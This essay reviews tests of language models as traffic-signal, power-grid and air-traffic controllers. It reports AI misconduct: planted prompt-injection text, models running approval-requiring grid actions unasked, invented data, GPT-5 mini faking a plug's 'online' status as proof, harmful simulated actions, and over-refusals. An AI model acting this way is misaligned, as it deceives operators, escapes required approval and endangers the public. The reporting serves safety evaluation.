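Outsiders can deliberately make a language model fail. CISA and its partners warn of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read. A conventional controller takes in a few numbers of a fixed kind, whereas a language model takes in a maintenance note and its own instructions as one stream of text. A sentence in the note saying that the shift manager has approved opening a breaker might therefore change what the model does. Average scores on benign questions don't show how large this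 risk is, because an attacker can keep trying until some input works.

Finally, all sites that run the same model share its faults. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name resembled that of the fictional target. Buying from different suppliers offers limited protection. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from three companies, and in one group of spatial questions, 15 of them failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three variants combined.

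Suppose an unusual storm affects 22 control centers and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mishandling it. If their errors are independent, the chance that two or more fail is about 1 in 4,400. If they all run the same model with the same fault, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 22 fail at once. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but if all 22 fail together, no neighboring center can take over the traffic.

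### Controllers make mistakes too

People who direct aircraft also make fatal errors, but few people conclude that humans should not do the job. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has completed its investigation, and its chair gave Congress the full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

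One controller was handling both the helicopters and the aircraft using the runways, a total of 12 about 90 seconds before the collision. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor reception cut out the word "circling", from which they could have learned that the jet would turn towards a different runway. The crew replied that they had the traffic in sight and would keep clear of it themselves, and the controller agreed.

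About 20 seconds before the collision, with a conflict alert sounding in the tower, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds at that moment, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The crew again said they had the aircraft in sight. The tower never warned the jet's crew about the helicopter.

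According to the NTSB, a standard safety alert, with the other aircraft's position and a definite instruction, could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. The overloaded controller asked a question instead, which took less mental effort. Others in the tower might have stepped in, but the assistant controller was writing down helicopter movements, and the supervisor, who had been working for more than four hours, later did not remember the alert.

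The first official causes date from well before that evening. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* first lists the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and its failure to review the route or act on earlier recommendations. It then lists the habit of relying on pilots to see and avoid each other, the crew's failure to do so, and the tower's errors under a high workload.

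The collision shows that "very few dangerous failures" cannot mean none. The conclusion still holds, because controllers do not work unchecked either. An assistant, a supervisor, a conflict alert, the pilots and the onboard collision warning systems are all there to catch a controller's mistakes. In Washington none of them prevented the accident, in several cases because the same busy few minutes had overloaded the people involved. If anything, the need for a working check applies to people as well.

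More is still known about how people fail than about how language models do. Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers took 14 to 204 seconds on average to notice abnormal events, depending on the event. Another found that after 90 minutes on task, people were slower to spot two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude. Observers at two FAA centers found that 15 percent of threats, such as a pilot reading back an instruction wrongly, led to an error, and that 13 percent of errors reduced the safety margin.

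Managers can use such findings to limit workloads and shifts, though they don't always. American controllers have an agreed limit of two hours without a break, but it does not cover their supervisors. Researchers are only beginning to produce comparable findings about what makes a language model more likely to fail.

Like machines, people sometimes invent facts. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about a treaty linked to an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

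### Rapid progress and repeatable output

Models are improving so quickly that the claim about unpredictable failures may not stay true for long. On the test of 16 correct answers, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50 percent and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74 percent. OpenAI's Astra model improved from 83 to 92 percent between versions 6 and 6.2. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anyone who defends the argument has to re-examine the evidence with each generation of models.

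A newer model is not always safer. Mythos 5 showed more biased reasoning than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises in respecting limits and another without them. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable, and it now regards leaving the exercises out as a mistake. Newer models also still refuse some harmless requests. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6 percent of its attempts at the harmless questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. An operator who installs an update therefore has a different system, and the old test results may no longer apply.

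An engineer also cannot tell from a better average where the remaining errors are. Kelly and colleagues looked at the groups of four question variants in which a model had made at least one mistake. For the 12 best models, the mistakes in 61 to 85 percent of those groups were confined to one variant, and the model answered the other three correctly on every try. An engineer who had tested only those three would have found no errors and approved the system. This is the most troubling evidence of unpredictable failure for anyone who has to certify a model, because certification depends on reasoning from tested cases to similar untested ones.

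Another possible response is to make the output repeatable. Cummings treats random variation as a property of all neural networks, but operators can often reduce it. A tester can then reproduce a fault, change something and see whether the fault has gone.

Removing randomness, however, would correct almost none of the errors made by GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model in the test. The model would answer 97.9 percent of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5 percent correctly all four times, so nearly all its errors were ones it made every time. Asking it several times and taking the most common answer would not correct those errors either. Repeatable output would also make identical models at many sites more likely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

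### Decisions that leave time for correction

The claim that a wrong decision takes effect before anyone can reverse it holds only where harm would occur before a correction could work, and the time budget shows which decisions those are. If a timing plan gives a side street too little green, a queue forms and the controller can lengthen the green in the next cycle. An air traffic controller who stops a climbing aircraft 1,000 feet below another also has time to reconsider.

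Even 20 seconds may be enough for some corrections. It was too short for the two airliners meeting head-on, but the NTSB's finding about the safety alert implies that it may have been enough over Washington. The aircraft there were much slower, and their crews only had to miss each other, not restore the full required separation. A prompt turn, climb or descent could have achieved that.

Designers can narrow the argument against unsupervised decisions by letting a model propose routes and sequences well ahead of time and leaving the last seconds to people or simple devices. But each decision limits the next, so a series of instructions that are each harmless and reversible could still send three aircraft towards the same point and leave a controller with no good option.

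### The comparison with today's system

Keeping AI out of these decisions also has a downside. The 2025 Scientific American article *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* describes short-staffed and overworked controllers, runway lights that depend on 1980s technology, and towers that still track aircraft on paper. If an imperfect model would cause fewer deaths than this system does, waiting for a perfect one would cause avoidable deaths. That argument is right in principle, because a model should be judged against how the current system actually performs, including on bad days.

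The NTSB later found that enough people were on duty on the night of the Washington collision, although the tower was below its target staffing level. The article, like much early coverage, had discussed the collision alongside staff shortages. The supervisor could have given the helicopters their own controller but did not, and more staff would not necessarily have changed that decision. Replacing the controller with a language model would not have changed the helicopter route.

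NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that the FAA also had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport and did not act in time. A language model might have helped by going through the data months earlier and pointing to the dangerous stretch of river, and people would have had weeks to check whether it was right. The argument against unsupervised decisions does not oppose advice that people have time to check.

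An unsupervised model has to do better than the best available alternative, not just better than an overworked controller. The NTSB recommends break limits for supervisors, conflict alerts that better convey severity, and cockpit displays that show nearby traffic, none of which needs a language model. Another option is AI that watches the runways and warns the controller, and the air traffic provider NATS has tested such a system at Heathrow. Its drawback is that people who depend on automation lower their guard, as Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot and instructor, told Scientific American.

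That comparison requires failure rates for both sides. Air traffic control has decades of accident records, while language models have none from doing the same job. Cummings acknowledges that AI of this kind cannot mature without exposure to the real world, but that early exposure puts the public at risk. Developers learned how often self-driving cars brake for nonexistent objects only by driving them on real roads. Cummings proposes building physical test ranges where systems can encounter rare situations under controlled conditions. Another option is to put the model to work behind a check that reliably catches its dangerous errors. Engineers can then count and study each blocked command as a failure without anyone getting hurt.

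## Tests of language models on road signals and power grids

Language models have no accident record as traffic controllers or grid operators, so what is known about their abilities in these roles comes from experiments, nearly all of them run in simulators.

### Spotting conflicts at an intersection

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Traffic Control Systems at Urban Intersections* (2025), first posted as a preprint in 2024, is an early proposal to replace traffic lights with a language model that follows every approaching vehicle and tells drivers to yield, slow down or stop.

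The researchers mainly tested whether a model could tell when vehicles were in conflict. They wrote a Python program that placed vehicles at random on the roads leading to a four-way intersection and gave each one a speed, lane, distance and destination. In one example, four cars approach from four directions at 40 km/h, each 80 metres away and about to turn left. The program labelled a scenario a conflict if two vehicles' paths crossed and they would arrive at nearly the same time, and it used right-of-way rules to decide which should wait. The model received the same facts as text and had to reach the same conclusion.

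The best model was OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini after the researchers trained it on 7,000 of these scenarios. It agreed with the program in 83 percent of 2,000 test cases, each with two to eight vehicles. Its F1 score, which combines the share of conflicts a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.84. Without the extra training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the program in 62 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. A version trained and tested only on scenes with eight vehicles agreed in 71 percent.

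Accuracy weights false alarms and missed conflicts equally, although a false alarm makes a driver stop unnecessarily and a missed conflict signals two drivers on crossing paths to continue. The best model missed 180 of the 1,000 conflicts. The article gives the share it caught as 0.85, but its own counts give 0.82. The higher figure matches the share of conflict-free scenes that the model recognised. At a junction with 30 such conflicts an hour, the model would miss about five of them. Most would not end in a crash, because drivers also watch the road, but no road authority would accept a signal that relied on them to do so.

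Even a perfect score would not have shown that the model was safe. The right answers came from a short program that applies fixed rules, so a model with 100 percent accuracy would only have matched software that is cheaper, faster and easier to check. The scenes contained no pedestrians or faulty detectors, and each ended with the model's answer, so no decision affected the next.

The researchers also scored the model's written advice with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a text's wording follows a reference. The model scored 0.91 for its decisions in scenes with four vehicles. But a 50-word instruction that matched the reference except for swapping the car that should wait and the car that should go would still score 0.96.

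GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, and current ones would probably do much better at this exercise. The weaknesses of the test would remain.

### Choosing the next green light

Newer systems keep the traffic lights and use a language model to choose which one turns green. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, HeraldLight.

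For each decision, the model receives a text description of the intersection, including the queue in each lane and a forecast of the queues up to 40 seconds ahead. A conventional program makes the forecast and estimates how long each queue needs to clear. It multiplies the number of vehicles in the longer lane by the average time each takes to leave, then adds a small correction. Eight cars at two seconds each, for example, need about 16 seconds. The model then outputs a phase and a green time, such as 15 seconds for east-west through traffic.

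The model can choose from only four phases, none of which gives crossing traffic a green light at the same time. The simulator adds three seconds of yellow and two seconds of red in all directions after each phase. No answer from the model can cause the deadliest signal error, so the test doesn't measure how often a model with more freedom would make it.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, to imitate ChatGPT's choices. ChatGPT then corrected the small model's faulty answers, and the team trained the model further on those corrections. On the busiest Hangzhou test, this second round cut the share of incoherent, repetitive or rule-breaking answers from 9.2 percent to 0.16 percent (9 of 5,525). At that rate, a junction that needs a decision every 20 seconds would still get an unusable answer about every three and a half hours. These figures also don't count answers that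 look sensible but are poor choices.

Guo and colleagues tested HeraldLight in CityFlow, a traffic simulator, with traffic data from 12 intersections in Jinan, 16 in Hangzhou and 196 in New York. Each test covered one hour. They compared it with fixed timing, with other language models and with MaxPressure, a simple rule that favours the directions with the greatest "pressure", calculated from queue lengths. The strongest rival was DynamicLight, which uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error. Two of the tests came out as follows, in seconds per vehicle:

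| Controller | Jinan 1: travel time | Jinan 1: waiting | Hangzhou 2: travel time | Hangzhou 2: waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 584 | 97 | 524 | 109 |
| MaxPressure | 283 | 45 | 348 | 71 |
| DynamicLight | 239 | 27 | 315 | 54 |
| HeraldLight | 235 | 41 | 298 | 120 |

HeraldLight had the shortest average travel time in all five Jinan and Hangzhou tests, but it beat DynamicLight by only 0.5 to 5.4 percent. The paper's headline gain of 20 percent apparently comes mostly from the much larger New York network. On average, vehicles waited longer at intersections with HeraldLight than with DynamicLight in all five tests, and in the second Hangzhou test they waited even longer than with signals that changed at random.

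The team also simulated extreme weather by reducing vehicles' acceleration, braking and top speed. HeraldLight's travel times rose by about 42 percent on average but were still the shortest of the three systems compared. The test slowed the traffic but left the rest of the system working normally.

### Why shorter journeys do not prove safety

Guo and colleagues measured average travel time, queue length and waiting time, but not collisions, near-misses or the longest time anyone had to wait. *ProcessLight* (2026), which describes a newer signal-timing system built on a language model, reports the same three averages as its main results.

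Crashes are too rare to count in a one-hour test, so engineers use substitute measures, two of which *HERMES* (2026) explains. Time-to-collision is how long two road users have until they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. Post-encroachment time is the gap between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other arriving there. If a turning car clears that point one second before a cyclist reaches it, the post-encroachment time is one second. According to *PRISA* (2026), the US Federal Highway Administration has a method for calculating both from simulated vehicle paths. Researchers who test signal timing could therefore report near-misses without putting real cars at risk. The results would depend on how realistic the simulated drivers were, since a simulation in which drivers never run red lights would leave out the near-misses this causes.

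A signal plan can cut delay and still be more dangerous. HeraldLight can choose any green time from zero to 40 seconds, and most of the greens it chose in New York lasted less than 20 seconds. Very short greens can cause rear-end collisions, which is why engineers set a minimum. A pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres per second also needs about 12 seconds to cross four lanes. If a simulator's score depends only on delay, a five-second green that clears a short queue will still score well.

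A roadside controller could enforce the minimum regardless of the model's output, and some designs, such as the one in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), filter that output. But overriding the model's output would change the timings, so the gains measured in the simulator might shrink.

### A language model on live signals

At least one language model already controls real traffic lights, according to its developers. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Traffic-R1* that their model manages signals used by more than 55,000 drivers a day. The team comes from two universities in Hong Kong and Guangzhou and the company PCITECH.

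Traffic-R1 is small enough to run on the kind of chip found in a phone, so it does not need a distant server. The developers first trained it on 3,000 traffic situations. For each, a model suggested a signal phase, a simulator checked the suggestion, and two human experts accepted or corrected it. The developers then trained Traffic-R1 further on a simulated grid of 16 intersections. Like HeraldLight, it chooses from a list of phases in which no two green movements conflict.

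Zou and colleagues report that average queues on the live network fell by more than 5 percent and that operators' work on phase planning and incidents fell by more than half. These results show that a language model can run live signals and may be useful, but they are not evidence about crashes. The lighter workload could weaken supervision if operators who no longer plan the phases also stop looking at them.

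Language models may offer only a modest gain over much simpler methods. *ProcessLight* reports that Traffic-R1 cut average travel time by 20 to 40 percent compared with fixed timing, but by only 1 to 4 percent compared with MaxPressure. A city that still uses fixed plans could get most of that reduction from MaxPressure, a rule that engineers can read and check.

Field evidence is scarce. In *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 transport systems built around language models and similar AI. Four of these, not including Traffic-R1, were for signal control and public operations, and none had been tested in real operation. Across all 42, they found one controlled real-world test, of a car, and no evidence from sustained routine use. They recommend leaving signal timing and hard safety limits to conventional controllers,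 and using language models to interpret incidents, suggest strategies and explain decisions.

### Leaving the calculations to solvers

Developers of AI for power grids often divide the work this way from the start. Because physical laws tie every part of an electrical network together, when one line fails, its power immediately shifts to others and may overload them. To predict the result, an engineer has to solve a large set of equations for the voltages and flows throughout the network. Conventional programs called solvers do this reliably and give the same answer each time, but a language model on its own guarantees neither.

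*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) has the language model handle only the conversation. An engineer might type "Increase the load for bus 10 to 50MW" (a bus is a connection point in the network). The model interprets the request, selects a solver and fills in its inputs. The solver does the calculation, other code checks the result, and the model explains it. Every number in the reply should match a stored result, so an engineer can trace it.

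The GridMind team tested six models on standard test networks rather than a real grid. On a network of 118 buses, all six found the cheapest safe output for each generator. The models then had to name the five lines whose failure would do the most harm. Five models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137 percent. GPT-5 Mini replaced one line and reported a worst overload of 165 percent. There was no reference answer to show which was right. A solver can calculate the effect of each failure exactly, but in GridMind the model still decides which results matter most.

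The solver's output also needs checking. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the solver reported success although the generators were producing 374 megawatts less than customers were using, which is impossible in a stable grid. The language model was a useful check here because it detected the gap and suggested that the load figures might be inconsistent.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a more recent control-room assistant with stricter limits. The assistant works with a digital twin (a computer model fed with real measurements) of the Greek transmission network. Its language model may use nine tools, for tasks such as retrieving data or simulating the loss of a line, and none of them operates real equipment. Software around the model blocks all other tools, limits the number of steps, requires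 approval for certain actions and inserts every number directly from the calculated results.

In 590 test runs, the assistant completed 93.7 percent of its tasks, and the surrounding software enforced its rules every time. Mylonas and colleagues then removed that software and let the same model use the tools directly. The model received 45 requests that should have needed approval and carried out all of them without asking. 61 percent of its answers contained at least one unsupported number, and in the 30 runs where data was missing, it made values up.

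The team also replaced the language model with a simple program that recognised a fixed vocabulary. The program completed 77 percent of the ordinary analysis tasks, compared with 92.5 percent for the model. The model added the ability to interpret requests that people worded in different ways or that needed several steps.

Misunderstanding a request can still be dangerous. In three runs, the task was to simulate the loss of two lines, but the model proposed simulating the loss of only one. The rules allowed this because the tool was permitted and the proposal waited for approval. An operator who overlooked the missing line would get a correct calculation for the loss of one line, and might conclude that the grid could survive the loss of both when it could not.

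### Home-energy agents in a power cut

In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) gave language models more freedom. They connected nine models to the real Home Assistant software, which is widely used to control household devices, and simulated the devices and power cuts in a house.

Before the power cut, each model had to store energy by charging an electric car. During the cut, the car powered the house, and the model had to keep critical devices running without draining the battery. Afterwards, it had to find devices that had come back switched off, disconnected or with the wrong settings, and return them to normal. The researchers ran 15 versions of the outage with four hours' warning, one hour's warning and none. They tested each model with two sets of instructions, one they had written themselves and one that an automatic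 optimiser had rewritten, for a total of 810 runs.

The table gives average results for five of the nine models, in percent. "Critical power" is the share of critical devices' demand that the model met during the outage.

| Model | Faults fixed, original instructions | Faults fixed, rewritten | Critical power, original | Critical power, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 96 | 94 | 93 | 77 |
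| Qwen3.8 27B | 94 | 94 | 84 | 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81 | 89 | 96 | 85 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56 | 29 | 95 | 87 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20 | 13 | 93 | 89 |

The best models were good at restoring the house, but Qwen3.8, which fixed 94 percent of faults, was the worst of the nine at supplying critical devices, so a single score would have been misleading. With the rewritten instructions, six models saved more of the battery but supplied less power to critical devices, which can include medical equipment such as breathing machines. An operator who improved the wording of the instructions after testing a model would have to test it again.

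Some individual errors are more worrying than the averages. After a disaster alert, GPT-5 nano started writing a software bug report instead of preparing the house. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, switched off a refrigerator that the system had labelled critical. GPT-5 mini could not reconnect a television's smart plug, so it sent a message that changed the plug's status to "online" and then used that status as proof that the plug was working.

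This behaviour hardly matters with a television plug, but in a substation it could make a dead sensor look healthy to any person or software relying on its status, including supervisors and safety programs.

These results are weak evidence about how language models would run a grid. All the runs used a single test house, which has no neighbouring regions to balance or high-voltage lines to overload. None of the nine models was among the strongest available in November 2026. But the experiment does show that a model can handle most of an emergency well and then do something its designers would not have thought to forbid.

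### What the simulators leave out

These tests rarely include the faults that occur in real equipment. HeraldLight receives queue lengths from the simulator, while a real detector may report a car that left ten minutes ago or miss a motorcycle. Mylonas and colleagues tested their assistant with missing data and corrupted measurements, and it usually reported the problem instead of guessing. Signal researchers could easily do the same by adding some false queue lengths to their simulations.

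Road users are also more varied than simulated cars. HeraldLight's four phases control vehicles going straight or turning left, and none is for pedestrians. Vehicles may turn right at any time, which on a real street could take them across the path of people on foot. Training on such roads does not include a wheelchair user who needs longer to cross, or a driver who stops in the junction to let an ambulance through.

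Rare events are missing largely because the tests are short. HeraldLight's seven one-hour tests are equivalent to about 460 hours, or 19 days, of operation at a single intersection. Heavy snow during a power cut on the evening of a football match might not happen for many years. Researchers can create such situations, but only the ones they think of. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, found a similar mismatch between benchmark tests and real operating demands in power systems, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks.

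The experiments also did not test how operators would react. In the Greek control-room tests, a program took the operator's place and automatically approved the model's proposals. A real dispatcher might notice the missing line in the simulation request, or might approve the request without reading it because the previous fifty had been correct.

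## Tests of AI in air traffic control

Controllers do most of their work by talking to pilots, so one way to test a language model is to have it handle radio calls. But a model can learn how controllers talk without learning how to control aircraft, and the difference is not always clear from a transcript.

### Nine models and one sightseeing flight

Ghazanfari and colleagues tested nine models in the role of controller, using the radio exchanges from a real flight. The pilot of a small Cessna, flying by sight, took off from Palo Alto and toured San Francisco Bay, talking to several towers and an approach facility. The researchers transcribed the exchanges by hand as 36 turns, each with a call from the pilot and the controller's reply. They gave each model the pilot's calls one at a time and compared its replies with the real controller's.

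Six of the models were fairly small open ones, and three were commercial: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model was tested with five prompts. The shortest gave the model its role and asked it to be concise. The second added the airport, the runway and some local frequencies, and the third added priorities, with safety first. For the fourth, a pilot picked out mistakes the models had made under the first three, and the researchers turned these into rules, such as a list of permitted frequencies. The fifth and longest also scripted replies to many of the pilots' calls.

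In half the conversations, the researchers gave the model the transcript of a different flight as an example. They also varied whether the record of the conversation so far contained the model's own replies or the real controller's. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 540 conversations and 19,440 replies.

Another model, GPT-5.5, graded 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5. They averaged about 4.1 for both callsign handling and conciseness, but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. The commercial models averaged 2.7 for correctness and the open ones 1.7. These scores overstate the models' performance, because GPT-5.5 graded only the 25 replies out of every 108 that most resembled the real controller's words.

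A human expert regraded 180 of the replies and gave them an average of 3.8 for correctness, compared with 2.9 from GPT-5.5. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, which probably brought the two sets closer together, so the true disagreement may be larger. But GPT-5.5 had graded these 180 replies above its overall average (2.9 against 2.1), so 3.8 is too high for a typical reply. Both graders scored correctness lower than any other criterion.

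A wrong heading in perfect phraseology is worse than a correct heading in odd phraseology, because people tend to listen harder when something sounds odd.

### How "Roger" took over

More detailed instructions did not help. When the models had an example flight to follow, they scored 0.244 on ROUGE-L with the shortest prompt and 0.159 with the longest. ROUGE-L measures similarity of wording and was also used in one of the traffic signal tests.

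Under the longest prompt, models often answered only "Roger". Each "Roger" stayed in the conversation and made another more likely. The replies became less similar to the real controller's within the first ten turns, and the similarity never recovered. In one conversation, the model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed when it should have ended radar service and handed the pilot to Hayward tower. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it handled the same call correctly. Across all nine models, the same replacement raised the average score under the longest prompt from 0.159 to 0.224.

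The experiment shows one poor reply leading to the next, but the effect was much narrower than suggested by the paper's conclusion that error accumulation is "a major source of failure". Correcting the history made no clear difference under the three shortest prompts.

The longest prompt also caused part of the problem. It tells the model to reply "Roger" in more than a dozen situations, including when the pilot reads back "at or below 1400". The real controller responded to that call by ending radar service, but the model that missed the handover was following its instructions. An engineer who scripts the answer to every expected call can script a wrong one, so the finding may be due as much to brittle scripts as to models losing track of the conversation.

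Correcting the history also lowered the average grade for avoiding invented facts, from 2.9 to 2.4. Real controllers mention wind and altimeter settings, and models that were shown this did the same but invented the values. An altimeter set one inch of mercury too high shows the aircraft about 1,000 feet above its true altitude, which is the full vertical separation that NATS trainees must keep.

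### How far "outside the control loop" follows

Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current language models "should remain outside the control loop". They would still allow the models to screen recordings, draft routine messages and help run training simulators.

This advice is sensible, but the experiment supports only part of it. The models had no radar, traffic data or live weather. At one point, the real controller warned the pilot about an aircraft at one o'clock, a mile away. Nobody, including an experienced controller, could have given that warning from the pilot's words alone. The low grades are therefore good evidence against controlling aircraft from the conversation alone, which hardly anyone proposes, but much weaker evidence about a model that receives every aircraft's position and can call on a program that predicts conflicts. In a 2024 experiment by Andriuškevičius and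 Sun, which Ghazanfari and colleagues cite, a language model with access to software functions resolved conflicts without human help.

The test also used only one flight, a sightseeing flight that involved few of the problems of keeping many airliners apart. The pilot's lines were fixed, whereas a real pilot would have queried some of the strange replies. Those queries might have corrected the model, or they might have taken up time on a busy frequency. Newer models have since replaced the commercial models tested.

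As noted earlier, the better reason for keeping language models out of the loop is that whoever wants to use them must show that dangerous failures are rare enough. Even a score of 5 out of 5 on this test would not show that.

### Counting errors by the harm they could do

A controller also has to understand what pilots say. Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, tested 11 language models on 1,000 radio messages from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. The models read an accurate transcript of each message and had to identify the speaker, the kind of action (such as taxiing, holding or giving way) and details such as the callsign, taxiway and runway, but they did not make any decisions.

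An ordinary accuracy score treats a missed greeting and a missed runway as equally bad. To correct this, the team asked five licensed tower controllers in Beijing how much each kind of detail matters for safety. On a scale from 0 to 1, callsigns came out at 1.00, runways and conditions on movement at 0.95, taxiways at 0.90, radio frequencies at 0.30 and greetings at 0.05. The score for each message is then:

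score = r × (total weight of the critical details the model got right ÷ total weight of all critical details)

If the model identifies the action correctly, r is 1. Otherwise it is 0 for a high-risk action, 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0.8 for a low-risk one. An instruction to give way has two critical details, the callsign (weighted 1.00) and the other vehicle (0.65). A model that recognises the instruction and the callsign but misses the other vehicle scores 1.00 ÷ 1.65, or about 0.61. A model that mistakes the instruction for a greeting scores 0, even if it gets both details right.

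The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.69, and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.68. The team also applied a stricter rule, under which a message scores zero if the action or any critical detail is wrong. Under this rule, GPT-5.1 scored 0.42 and every other model scored below 0.27. The difference was large for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.86 on the usual measure of finding details but 0.26 under the strict rule.

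The models had particular difficulty with runways. Two of the Qwen models identified fewer than a fifth of them correctly, while the leading models got callsigns and frequencies right more than 94 percent of the time. Only 68 of the 4,779 labelled details were runways, so a model could miss every one and still get 98.6 percent of the details right. At a busy airport, misidentifying one runway could put a taxiing aircraft in front of a landing one.

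The explanation that errors concentrate in the most dangerous details fits the weaker models better than the strongest. When Chang and colleagues weighted the details by importance but ignored mistakes about the action, GPT-5.1 scored 0.88, up from 0.75 without weighting. Its score fell to 0.68 only when mistakes about the action also counted. GPT-5.1 was therefore fairly good at the important details but often wrong about the kind of message. Some of those mistakes may have been debatable, since the models weren't trained on the team's nine categories and a short radio message can fit more than one. A detail also counted as wrong unless nearly all its words matched the reference. None of these models is its developer's latest, and some extra training on the categories would probably raise the scores.

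Speed was also a problem. Gemini 3 Flash took an average of 16 seconds per message and GPT-5.1 took 4. Two airliners flying head-on from 5 nautical miles apart would cover most of that distance in the time Gemini took to interpret a pilot's message.

### From transcripts to radio speech

Controllers hear clipped, accented speech over a noisy radio rather than reading accurate transcripts. For a more realistic test, the team had speech recognition programs transcribe the Changi recordings and gave the results to GPT-4o-mini.

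GPT-4o-mini scored 0.45 with accurate transcripts. It scored between 0.04 and 0.07 with transcripts from four versions of Whisper, a widely used speech recognition program, and 0.01 with transcripts from another program, wav2vec2. It scored zero with all five under the strict rule. The model could often still tell what kind of action a message was about, but the callsigns, runways and taxiways were lost.

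GPT-4o-mini is small and old, and had scored only 0.16 under the strict rule even with perfect transcripts. The speech programs were general-purpose, although other researchers have adapted such programs to air traffic radio. A system built for the job would surely do better, so the figures do not measure how often current AI fails on the radio.

Still, much of the error arose in transcription, before the text reached the language model. A stronger model cannot recover a runway number missing from the transcript. It could request a repeat from the pilot, as controllers do, but only if it detected the gap. The helicopter crew in the Washington collision did not know that they had missed the word "circling".

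### An exam for trainee controllers

Unlike these two studies, Project Bluebird tests the central skill of tactical control, which is keeping aircraft apart. The project is a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its two experimental agents, Hawk and Falcon, are the rule-based system and the optimiser described earlier, not language models.

Carvell and colleagues gave both agents the practical exam from the five-month basic course that NATS runs for trainee controllers. The exam consists of three half-hour simulations in a fictional airspace called Medway. The developers could practise on about 30 training exercises but did not see the exam in advance. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report. A certified assessor then read the three reports and graded each skill as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The exam has no fixed pass mark, and the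 assessor may forgive a small, isolated error but not a pattern of small errors.

| Agent and exam date | Skills graded satisfactory | Skills graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

"Coordination" here means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed level. Hawk missed three of these levels in January. Its developers then changed its rules so that it gave more priority to exit levels, detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the right level. Because Hawk is built from rules, its developers can find and rewrite the rule behind anything an instructor objects to, which nobody can do with a language model.

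A trainee must be satisfactory in every skill to pass, so both agents failed. Their exam was also easier than a human trainee's, because they sent instructions directly to the simulated aircraft and the researchers left out communication and human factors, such as how a trainee recovers from a mistake. Trainees take the basic course well before they handle real traffic.

An exam graded by instructors' judgement is reliable only if the instructors agree with each other, so the researchers had at least seven of them independently grade 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by the agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was only 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The instructors were no less consistent when grading the agents than when grading the trainees.

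Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, blamed limited processing power for some of the failures in CANSO's interview *Exploring the potential of AI*. The team had to reduce how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam, which made its long-term planning worse. Cannon did not name the agent, but the description fits Falcon, which searches through many possible plans. Faster computers may well fix this for Falcon. Limited processing power is less likely to explain why Hawk, which follows a decision tree, was still failing on safety in August.

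### Why separation that held still failed

Both agents failed on safety, although no aircraft came too close to another in any of the exam runs that the assessors describe. The assessor's comments on Hawk list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

"Ensuring" separation is stricter than maintaining it. An instruction ensures separation if the aircraft will stay apart even when the wind changes, the pilot reacts slowly or the aircraft climbs more slowly than expected. A controller who relies on everything going as predicted may maintain separation but has not ensured it.

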